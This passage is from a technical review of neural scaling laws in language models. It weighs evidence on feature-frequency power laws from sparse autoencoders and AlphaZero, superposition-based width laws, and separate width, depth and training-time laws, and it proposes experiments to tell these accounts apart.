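Another problem is that the clusters contain only skills that the smallest model has already learned, while the scaling law depends on skills it hasn't learned yet. A larger sample would not fix this. The largest Pythia model in the comparison has over 300 times as many parameters and so, by the theory, over 300 times as many skills. Their frequencies would have to follow the same power law far beyond any rank that this experiment could reach, and only clustering in larger models could test whether they do.

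### Features found by autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders provide much longer lists of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They report an apparently systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how many latents an autoencoder needs before it has one for that concept.

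Such a relationship could be used to measure s. Suppose every concept needs one latent, and autoencoders find concepts in order of frequency. The dictionary size at which a concept first appears then equals its frequency rank, and a concept ten times rarer needs a dictionary 10^(1/s) times as large, which is 8.4 times for s = 1.083 and 5.5 times for s = 1.35. The advantage is that we can count how often a concept occurs in text without looking at the latents or a loss curve.

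It's unclear whether the size of a dictionary should include dead latents, which Templeton and colleagues define as those that did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Suppose the rarest concepts in the largest dictionary were 30 times rarer than those in the smallest. Then s would be 0.98 if all latents were counted and 1.40 if only live ones were. Some dead latents may represent very rare concepts, since a concept that occurs on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample. But Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead latents, which suggests that most of them are failures of the method.

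A quicker approach is to rank the latents by how often they fire. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) did this for three autoencoders trained on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, with about 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 latents. On 100,000 new tokens, firing frequency fell with rank as a rough power law in the middle of the range, with s between 1.00 and 1.20. The curves were slightly flatter for autoencoders with more latents. Frequency fell much faster than the power law among the least used latents.

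Neither end of such a curve is reliable evidence of how often features occur in language. Each of these autoencoders represents every token with a fixed number of latents, 256 in the largest. If the latents' frequencies followed a power law with s = 1.1 throughout, the most common latent would fire 35 times per token, but a latent can fire at most once per token. The curve must therefore bend at the top, whatever the features of language are like. At the bottom, the same power law predicts that the rarest latent would fire about 18 times in the sample of 100,000 tokens, so chance is not enough to explain the sharp drop. Either the features of language run out there, or the autoencoders learned their rarest few thousand latents badly.

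Measured exponents depend too much on the choice of autoencoder for Peter and Søgaard's values, between 1.00 and 1.20, to be taken literally. If they were, they would match the Pythia slope, with or without a constant, come close to the coupled fit of Videau and colleagues, and count against 1.35. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath had measured firing-frequency exponents of only 0.57 and 0.74 in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which were also trained on Gemma 2 models. Peter and Søgaard note that Gemma Scope used at least ten times as much training data as they did and a different activation function. The two studies report exponents from 0.57 to 1.20 for the same family of models, a wider range than the gap between 1.08 and 1.35.

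Peter and Søgaard also measured each latent's average squared activation, which reflects both how often it fires and how strongly. This quantity fell with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27. When they cut a dictionary down to a smaller size, keeping the latents with the highest average squared activation gave better reconstructions than keeping the most frequent ones. A feature's frequency is therefore only part of its value to the autoencoder. If the same is true of skills in a language model, the required power law applies to frequency multiplied by the saving in loss, so testing it would require measuring the savings as well as the frequencies.

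Values for images are higher and vary more. In *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026), the share of images in which each latent fires followed power laws with s between 1.20 and 2.32 across seven datasets, including birds, cars, food and flowers. A larger exponent means that less of the total lies in the tail, so these distributions are less heavy-tailed than language, although the paper describes them as more so. The spread matters more here than the values, which can't be carried over to text. If s differs this much between datasets, the skills account predicts that networks trained on them will have very different scaling exponents, and testing this would take less compute with image models than with language models.

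### Why latents are a biased sample

A latent's firing frequency may differ from the frequency of the concept it is named after. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Researchers name a latent after the examples that activate it most strongly, while a frequency count also includes every weak activation. If weak, irrelevant activations are more common for some latents than for others, they change the ranking of latents by frequency as well as the measured frequencies.

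Autoencoders also miss rare features. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error, so training is unlikely to give it a latent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial datasets for testing autoencoders, notes that very rare features are hard to learn and that very common ones dominate the loss. *Position* (2025) reports an experiment on artificial clusters of data with s = 2, where the ten most common clusters would contain over 90% of the examples. The autoencoders recovered only the few most common clusters well.

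If an autoencoder found every feature above some frequency and none below it, the list would simply end early and its slope would be correct. A gradual loss of rare features is more harmful. Suppose the chance of finding a feature falls as its frequency to the power g. The features that remain then move up in rank, and the apparent exponent is

s / (1 − g s).

With g = 0.2, a feature is 37% less likely to be found than one ten times as common. A true s of 1.2 would then be measured as 1.58. This modest bias shifts s by more than the difference between the values that the two loss fits require.

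Feature splitting biases the estimate in the opposite direction. In the experiment with s = 2, the number of latents allocated to a cluster grew as its frequency to the power 1.256, so a cluster ten times as common received about 18 times as many latents. If these latents shared the cluster's examples equally, each would fire about half as often as a latent for the rarer cluster, and a ranking by firing frequency would put the rarer cluster's latents first. Nobody knows how far the effects of missing and split features cancel out in a real dictionary, so the exponents measured so far could be too high or too low.

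Some of the apparent support for power-law feature frequencies is circular. *SynthSAEBench* uses Zipf frequencies by default on the grounds that concept frequencies in natural data follow power laws, and it cites the quantization paper, among other works, as support. In that paper, Michaud and colleagues assumed the power law and then found a rough measurement compatible with it. The assumption is sensible for a benchmark, but results on such data can't add to the evidence about language.

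### Positions in board games

Board games avoid the problem of listing features because one can count positions exactly. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that Zipf's law holds for the positions in games played by AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. They attribute this to the way games branch.

If players choose moves at random and every position allows ten moves, there are ten possible positions after one move, and each occurs in a tenth of games. After two moves there are 100, and each occurs in a hundredth of games. Every tenfold rise in the number of positions comes with a tenfold fall in their frequency, so s is about 1 without any special property of the game. Real players prefer some moves to others, which changes the details.

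Neumann and Gros found that the networks reduced their error on common positions first, then on rarer ones, as the quantization model predicts. The common positions come early in a game and are harder to evaluate, so difficulty can't explain this order. In some games, larger networks stopped improving or got worse, which is known as inverse scaling. These games had unusual frequency curves, with positions from the end of the game among the most common. That can happen when captures empty the board and many different games reach the same few endings. Neumann and Gros present evidence that larger networks improved on these unimportant positions at the expense of important early ones.

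The AlphaZero results are some of the best evidence that frequencies affect scaling in a system that wasn't built to test the theory. They also show that learning the most frequent things first helps only if those things matter. But the link between odd frequency curves and inverse scaling is still a correlation across a handful of games, which also differ in other ways. Positions are also different from skills, because a network that learns to evaluate one position can evaluate many similar ones. And AlphaZero produces its own training data, so the frequencies change as the network gets stronger, whereas text stays the same when a larger model is trained on it.

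### Evidence that does not depend on the loss curve

All the measurements from language models start with features that some network has already learned. A list of features compiled without using a model would be better. Researchers could count how often each town in a gazetteer, each species in a field guide and each function in a programming library appears in the training text before looking at any model.

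If several kinds of feature follow power laws with different exponents s, the kind with the smallest s supplies most of the rare features, because its frequencies fall most slowly. A list of features that omits this kind could look complete and still give too large an s. Adding more kinds of feature and checking whether the combined exponent keeps falling would show how serious this problem is.

The alternative is to change the frequencies and see whether the scaling law follows. One could invent a large number of unrelated facts, mix them into training text with a chosen s, train models of several sizes for each mixture and measure the loss on the facts. Assuming that the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, the accounts predict these values of α_N for a very long list:

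| Chosen s | Skills account | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The skills and superposition accounts make identical predictions when s is 1.5 or more, because the width exponent of 2(s − 1) that Liu and colleagues observed for steep frequencies becomes s − 1 when expressed in parameters. The accounts can be distinguished only when frequencies are fairly flat and the list of facts is long. With s = 1.1 and 10,000 facts, the slope in the skills account would be 0.49 for a model that had learned 1,000 of them, which is almost exactly the value for superposition. With a million facts, it would be 0.20.

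The experiment would also need models trained on equally common facts, because Barkeshli and colleagues obtained power laws from random graphs whose nodes were about equally common. A power law at one value of s would therefore prove little. If α_N rose with s as the first column does, that would be strong evidence for the skills account. If α_N stayed the same from equal frequencies up to s = 1.5, frequencies could not be setting the exponent for these facts, though they might still matter for skills that build on one another.

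## Whether interference explains how loss falls with width in real language models

Liu and colleagues tested whether the 1/m law of their toy model holds in real language models. They measured the loss and the overlap between the directions for different tokens, and found that both fall with width at about the predicted rate. Showing that the overlaps cause the loss is harder, partly because wider language models are usually deeper too.

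### Overlaps and losses in four model families

The tests used four public model families: OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2. Each model multiplies its final hidden state, a list of m numbers, by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as that feature's direction.

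Every row had a nonzero length, and the vocabularies were much larger than the widths, so the researchers concluded that all these models are in strong superposition. They then scaled the rows to length 1 and averaged the squared overlap over all pairs. The averages fell roughly as 1/m, but the points were noisy and they did not fit a line to them.

To measure the loss, they ran each model on 10,000 passages from each of four collections: Wikipedia articles, web text, books and the Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text. They fitted

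L = C / m^α_m + constant,

with the same C and α_m for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 pairs of family and collection. The constants absorb the unpredictability of the text and the differences in how the families were trained. The fit gave α_m = 0.91 ± 0.04. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each model supplies four losses that are far from independent.

A second estimate comes from the Chinchilla models, whose parameter count N grew with width m as m^2.52. If the loss falls as N^(−0.35), it falls with width as m^(−0.88), with an uncertainty of 0.06 in the exponent. Both estimates of the exponent's magnitude are about two standard errors below 1.

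### From squared error to cross-entropy

Squared overlaps matter in the toy model because its loss is a squared error. Language models use cross-entropy, so Liu and colleagues need a separate argument. They consider an ideal case in which the layers have done their work perfectly and the final hidden state points exactly along the row W_i of the correct token, with length 1. The correct token then has a score of |W_i|. Any other token j has a score of a_j = W_i·W_j/|W_i|, which would be zero if the two directions did not overlap. The loss is

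L = ln(1 + the sum over j ≠ i of e^(a_j − |W_i|)).

When a_j is small, e^(a_j) is about 1 + a_j + a_j²/2. When the whole sum is small, ln(1 + x) is about x. Together these give

L ≈ e^(−|W_i|) × (n − 1 + the sum of a_j + half the sum of a_j²).

The n − 1 wrong tokens would add the same loss at any width. The sum of the overlaps a_j would be zero if positive and negative overlaps cancelled. The researchers expect a small positive constant instead, because tokens that can follow the same words, such as "cats" and "dogs" after "I like", get similar directions. Only the sum of squares falls as 1/m. This term remains even when the overlaps cancel, because the exponential function is curved. For example, overlaps of 0.2 and −0.2 multiply the weights of two wrong tokens by 1.22 and 0.82, which average 1.02 instead of 1.

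The result depends heavily on the row lengths. If rows became longer by 1 as models grew, the factor e^(−|W_i|) would divide the loss by 2.7, which would obscure the effect of width. Liu and his coauthors found that the average row length hardly changes with model size. In a real model, however, the scores also depend on the length of the hidden state, which the derivation sets to 1.

The approximations work only if the rows are neither too short nor too long. With 50,257 tokens, the sum is below 1 only for rows longer than about 10.8, and the overlaps are small only if the rows are much shorter than √m. For rows of length 12, a typical a_j is 0.43 in 768 dimensions and 0.19 in 4,096, so the expansion is reasonable for models of ordinary size.

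The size of the effect is a bigger problem. For random directions and rows of equal length, one can estimate the loss without assuming that its sum is small. At a width of 768, overlap adds at most about 0.05 nats, whatever the row length, and at 4,096 it adds less than 0.01. Models with 100 million parameters are typically about 768 wide, and in the refitted Chinchilla law their limited size accounts for 0.80 nats of loss. In this ideal case, overlap between output tokens has the right exponent but explains less than a tenth of that loss.

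Overlap may hurt real predictions more, because several tokens are usually plausible and the hidden state has to give each of them the right score. Features can also interfere inside the network, before the output matrix. The derivation covers neither effect. The toy model's exponent could still hold even if interference adds more loss, but that needs a separate argument.

### What the overlaps can show

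An untrained model with random rows would pass the overlap test. For 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, random directions have an average squared overlap of 0.00130, and the lowest possible average is 0.00128. A value near 1/m is therefore not evidence that training packed the directions well.

The average squared overlap could have been higher than 1/m, though, if tokens crowded into part of the space. If one pair in a thousand had an overlap of 0.5 because the tokens had similar meanings, those pairs alone would add 0.00025 to the average, about as much as random directions give at a width of 4,096. The average would then level off as models widened. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), notes that the measured average keeps falling, with no sign of levelling off. He takes this to mean either that interference is large compared with overlap from real similarity, or that models need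 to represent many more features than they have dimensions.

A better test of packing would compare how much the overlaps vary. In the toy model, the absolute sizes of the overlaps among frequent features mostly varied less than those of random vectors. Liu and colleagues also computed the variance of the overlaps in the language models, but used it only to calculate the average squared overlap.

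The nonzero row lengths are also weaker evidence than they seem. In the toy model, the network ignores a feature whose row is all zeros. In a language model, a row of zeros would give a token a score of zero in every context, which may be too high for a rare token. As Liu and his coauthors suggest, training should instead give such a token a row that points away from the others, to keep its score low. A nonzero row may therefore mean only that the model has learned when not to predict the token.

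Tokens also don't cover all of a model's features. A model may represent the topic of a passage or the speaker of a sentence, and neither has a row in the output matrix. In their September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output matrix but don't show what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole.

### Overlapping directions with a different exponent

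Another toy model shows that average overlaps of 1/m do not guarantee a loss that falls as 1/m. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. Every token has a fixed random direction in m dimensions, and a trainable matrix turns this direction into predictions for the next token. Enoch and Dohmatob calculate the lowest squared error that any matrix can reach and compare it with the error of a bigram model without the m-dimensional bottleneck.

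If there is plenty of data, the extra error depends on the token frequencies:

| Frequency exponent s | Extra error when m is much smaller than the vocabulary size n |
|---|---|
| above 1 | falls as m^(−(s−1)) |
| exactly 1 | proportional to ln(n/m)/ln n |
| below 1 | hardly falls until m is a sizeable fraction of n |

With s = 1 and 50,257 tokens, widening the model from 768 to 4,096 dimensions would remove about 40% of the extra error, compared with 81% under a 1/m law. The log-log slope would be only 0.24 at the smaller width and 0.40 at the larger, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 0.91 in language models.

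Enoch and Dohmatob also fitted the model to real text from WikiText-2 and OpenWebText, where they measured s at about 0.94. The errors closely matched their formulas across different widths and vocabulary sizes.

Every token has a direction in this model, and the squared overlap between random directions averages 1/m. Yet for s above 1 the exponent is s − 1, the same as in weak superposition, because this model's readout is linear, whereas the toy model of Liu and his coauthors uses a ReLU and a bias that remove most of the interference. Their claim that frequencies hardly affect the exponent therefore depends on the readout as well as the geometry.

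Language models use a softmax and learn their token directions, so the bigram exponents may not apply to them. A small experiment could test whether these differences matter. Researchers could add a softmax and learned token directions to the bigram model one at a time, train it with cross-entropy, and vary s. If the exponent moved to about 1 for every s below 1.5, that would show that the toy result carries over to next-token prediction. If it still depended on s, the agreement in language models would need another explanation.

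### Wider models are also deeper

For large transformers, the parameter count N is roughly 12m²ℓ, where m is the width and ℓ is the number of layers. Designers add layers as they add width, so N grows faster than the m² expected at fixed depth. It grows as about m^2.5 in the four open families, and almost as m³ for the largest models. The fitted α_m of 0.91 therefore describes how loss falls when width and depth increase together.

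The Chinchilla estimate has the same weakness. It converts α_N into a width exponent, so any theory that gives an α_N of 0.35 passes the test equally well. The quantization model gives this value with s = 1.35, without any interference.

Liu and colleagues reply that the loss from limited size may be the sum of a width term for imperfect representation and a depth term for imperfect processing. For a given number of parameters, the best shape balances the two. If the terms are A/m^x and B/ℓ^y, the lowest loss for fixed m²ℓ occurs where

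x × A/m^x = 2y × B/ℓ^y.

The two terms then stay in proportion as the model grows, so the total falls as m^(−x). If designers always chose the best shape, the exponent measured against width would be the true width exponent, even though depth also changes.

Liu and his coauthors describe the shapes of current models as near the optimum, but the loss changes little around it, so models can have nearly the lowest loss even if their depth grows at the wrong rate. If depth ℓ grew in proportion to width m, a loss that fell as 1/ℓ would also fall as 1/m, even if width made no difference. Liu and his coauthors don't know how loss depends on depth, so they can't predict the best shape or α_N. They also expect depth to matter more beyond 70 billion parameters, because models between 70 and 700 billion seem to have grown mainly in depth.

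### Separate laws for width, depth and training time

In later work, Liu proposes a separate scaling law for depth. Measurements suggest that each layer of a language model changes the hidden states a little and that most layers do similar work. If ℓ layers make independent errors of the same size and the model averages over them, the squared error falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead approximated a smooth process in small steps, the error could fall as 1/ℓ³.

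Training time has a third law. To give one token a probability near 1, a softmax needs a large gap between its score and the others, and the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves. Liu finds that the loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), where τ is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If a model sees each token once, τ is about proportional to the amount of data D. The combined law is

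L = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + c_D/D^(1/3) + constant.

Liu fitted this formula with free exponents to the roughly 200 lowest-loss runs in the reconstructed Chinchilla data. The exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, and the average error was 0.4% of the loss. This is better evidence for an inverse width law than the original fit was, because the formula has a separate term for depth. The depth exponent also fits averaging better than it fits the smooth process.

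At the best shape, width m and depth ℓ grow in proportion, so the parameter count N grows as m³ and α_N is 1/3, close to the refitted 0.348. The law may also explain why the earlier width exponents were slightly below 1. If N grows only as m^2.5 and the shapes stay close enough to the best one, an α_N of 1/3 corresponds to an α_m of about 0.84.

The quoted errors probably understate the uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues found a data exponent of 0.366 ± 0.02 from nearly the same runs, so the choice of formula and runs changes the exponent by more than the quoted error of either fit. The law also adds the three terms as if they were independent. Videau and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found that formulas in which model size and data interact fit better than the additive Chinchilla form. Liu acknowledges such interactions but expects them to become less important in large, well-trained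 models.

The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) goes further, proposing that the exponents 1, 1 and 1/3 hold for all current language models and that data and architecture affect only the coefficients c. On this view, changing the feature frequencies would change c_m but not the power of m, at least over a wide range. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and models that run the same layers repeatedly should also have these exponents, though c_ℓ may change.

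Most of their fits fix the exponents in advance. These fits can show that the law is compatible with the data, but not that other exponents would fit worse. For Pythia, they estimate c_m, c_ℓ and the constant from only six models, and call the evidence for width and depth less conclusive than the evidence for time. They also use the Farseer models, whose losses are consistent with an α_N of 1/3. But width and depth grow in exact proportion in this family, so its losses cannot be used to separate their effects.

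The time law is better supported. Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent as a free parameter for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37, well above the data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from text statistics. Liu and Gore suggest that both could be right, because the data's statistics might set the exponent early in training, while predictions are still spread over many tokens, and the softmax might set it later.

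Their coefficients also imply that, at the best shape, width contributes twice as much loss as depth. When model size and data are balanced for a fixed computing budget, the contributions of data, width and depth are in the ratio 3:2:1, so interference could account for at most a third of the reducible loss. For a model with 100 million parameters, width would contribute about 0.53 of the 0.80 nats due to limited size. That is still more than ten times what overlap between output tokens adds in the ideal case.

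### Different shapes at the same size

Comparing models with the same number of parameters but different shapes can separate the effects of width and depth. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 152 shapes at 12 sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Their models read text one byte at a time, so the vocabulary has only 256 tokens.

They were interested in overlap across the whole network. For every pair of input coordinates, they multiplied the output's responses to small changes in the two coordinates and averaged the product over examples. The overall size of the resulting table, F, is large if the output responds strongly to the input or if many input changes affect the output in the same way. They call this shared response "gradient superposition".

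At each of the five sizes from 10 to 50 million parameters, shapes with a lower loss tended to have a smaller F, with correlations of at least 0.95. The relationship disappeared at some smaller sizes, with correlations of −0.19 at 1 million parameters and −0.06 at 1.6 million. Sun and colleagues suggest that good shapes amplify errors less. They could prove a version of this for linear regression because noise that the model has fitted adds the same amount to the expected error and to F.

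For language models the link is only a correlation, and F mixes the strength of the response with its overlap. A low F also doesn't guarantee that a network represents its features well. In one of Sun and colleagues' toy experiments, always predicting the average training example gave an F of zero and a slightly lower loss than the trained network did. They say that a causal test would have to change how a model amplifies errors while keeping its architecture fixed.

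Their measurements of model shape bear more directly on the width law. A formula that treats depth and width separately predicted the losses at held-out sizes with a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.084 for a formula based on size alone. The best depth grew as about N^0.46, which implies that the best width grew as N^0.27, whereas the combined law predicts that both grow as N^(1/3).

If the loss is the sum of a width term and a depth term, these growth rates imply that the width exponent is about 1.7 times the depth exponent, so a width exponent of 1 would require a depth exponent of 0.59. But the models were small, and the number of attention heads and the shape of the feed-forward layers changed along with the width. The result is a reason to doubt that the depth exponent is always 1, but it doesn't give a reliable value for large models.

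The small vocabulary of byte-level models offers another test. By the formula N ≈ 12m²ℓ, a model with 50 million parameters and 40 layers, the best depth found at that size, would be about 320 wide. A model that wide could give all 256 tokens perpendicular directions, which would remove interference between them at the output. If the loss continues to fall as 1/m beyond a width of 256, the features that interfere must be something other than tokens.

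### Changing width or interference alone

Shi and colleagues see the match in exponents as a reason to test whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss. The simplest such test is to vary width at fixed depth, with enough training that training time does not limit the loss.

Suppose a model starts at its best shape, with two-thirds of its size-related loss due to width and a third due to depth. The combined law then makes different predictions from an account in which only the parameter count matters, with α_N = 0.35:

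| Change | Size-related loss left, combined law | Size-related loss left, parameter count only |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the width | 67% | 62% |
| Four times the width | 50% | 38% |
| Eight times the width | 42% | 23% |
| Eight times the depth | 71% | 48% |

Doubling the width would hardly distinguish the two laws. Over a larger range of widths the difference is clear, because under the combined law the loss levels off once depth becomes the limit. Each model would need its own tuned learning rate, since a poorly tuned wide model could also make the loss seem to level off.

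A width exponent of 1 at fixed depth would confirm the width law but not its cause, because Bahri and colleagues derived the same exponent for networks that are wide relative to their data without relying on interference between features. To test the cause, researchers would have to change the interference without changing the rest of the network. They can't reduce the average squared overlap much, because it is already close to the geometric minimum, but they can increase it.

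One test is to retrain the model with its layers at full width but the rows of the output matrix confined to half of the m dimensions, which doubles their average squared overlap. If overlap between output tokens causes the whole width term, that term should double, raising the loss of a model with 100 million parameters by about 0.53 nats. The ideal case in the cross-entropy derivation predicts a rise of only about 0.05 nats. A rise near 0.05 would mean that most of the width effect arises inside the layers, and the next step would be to narrow the hidden state between layers in the same way.
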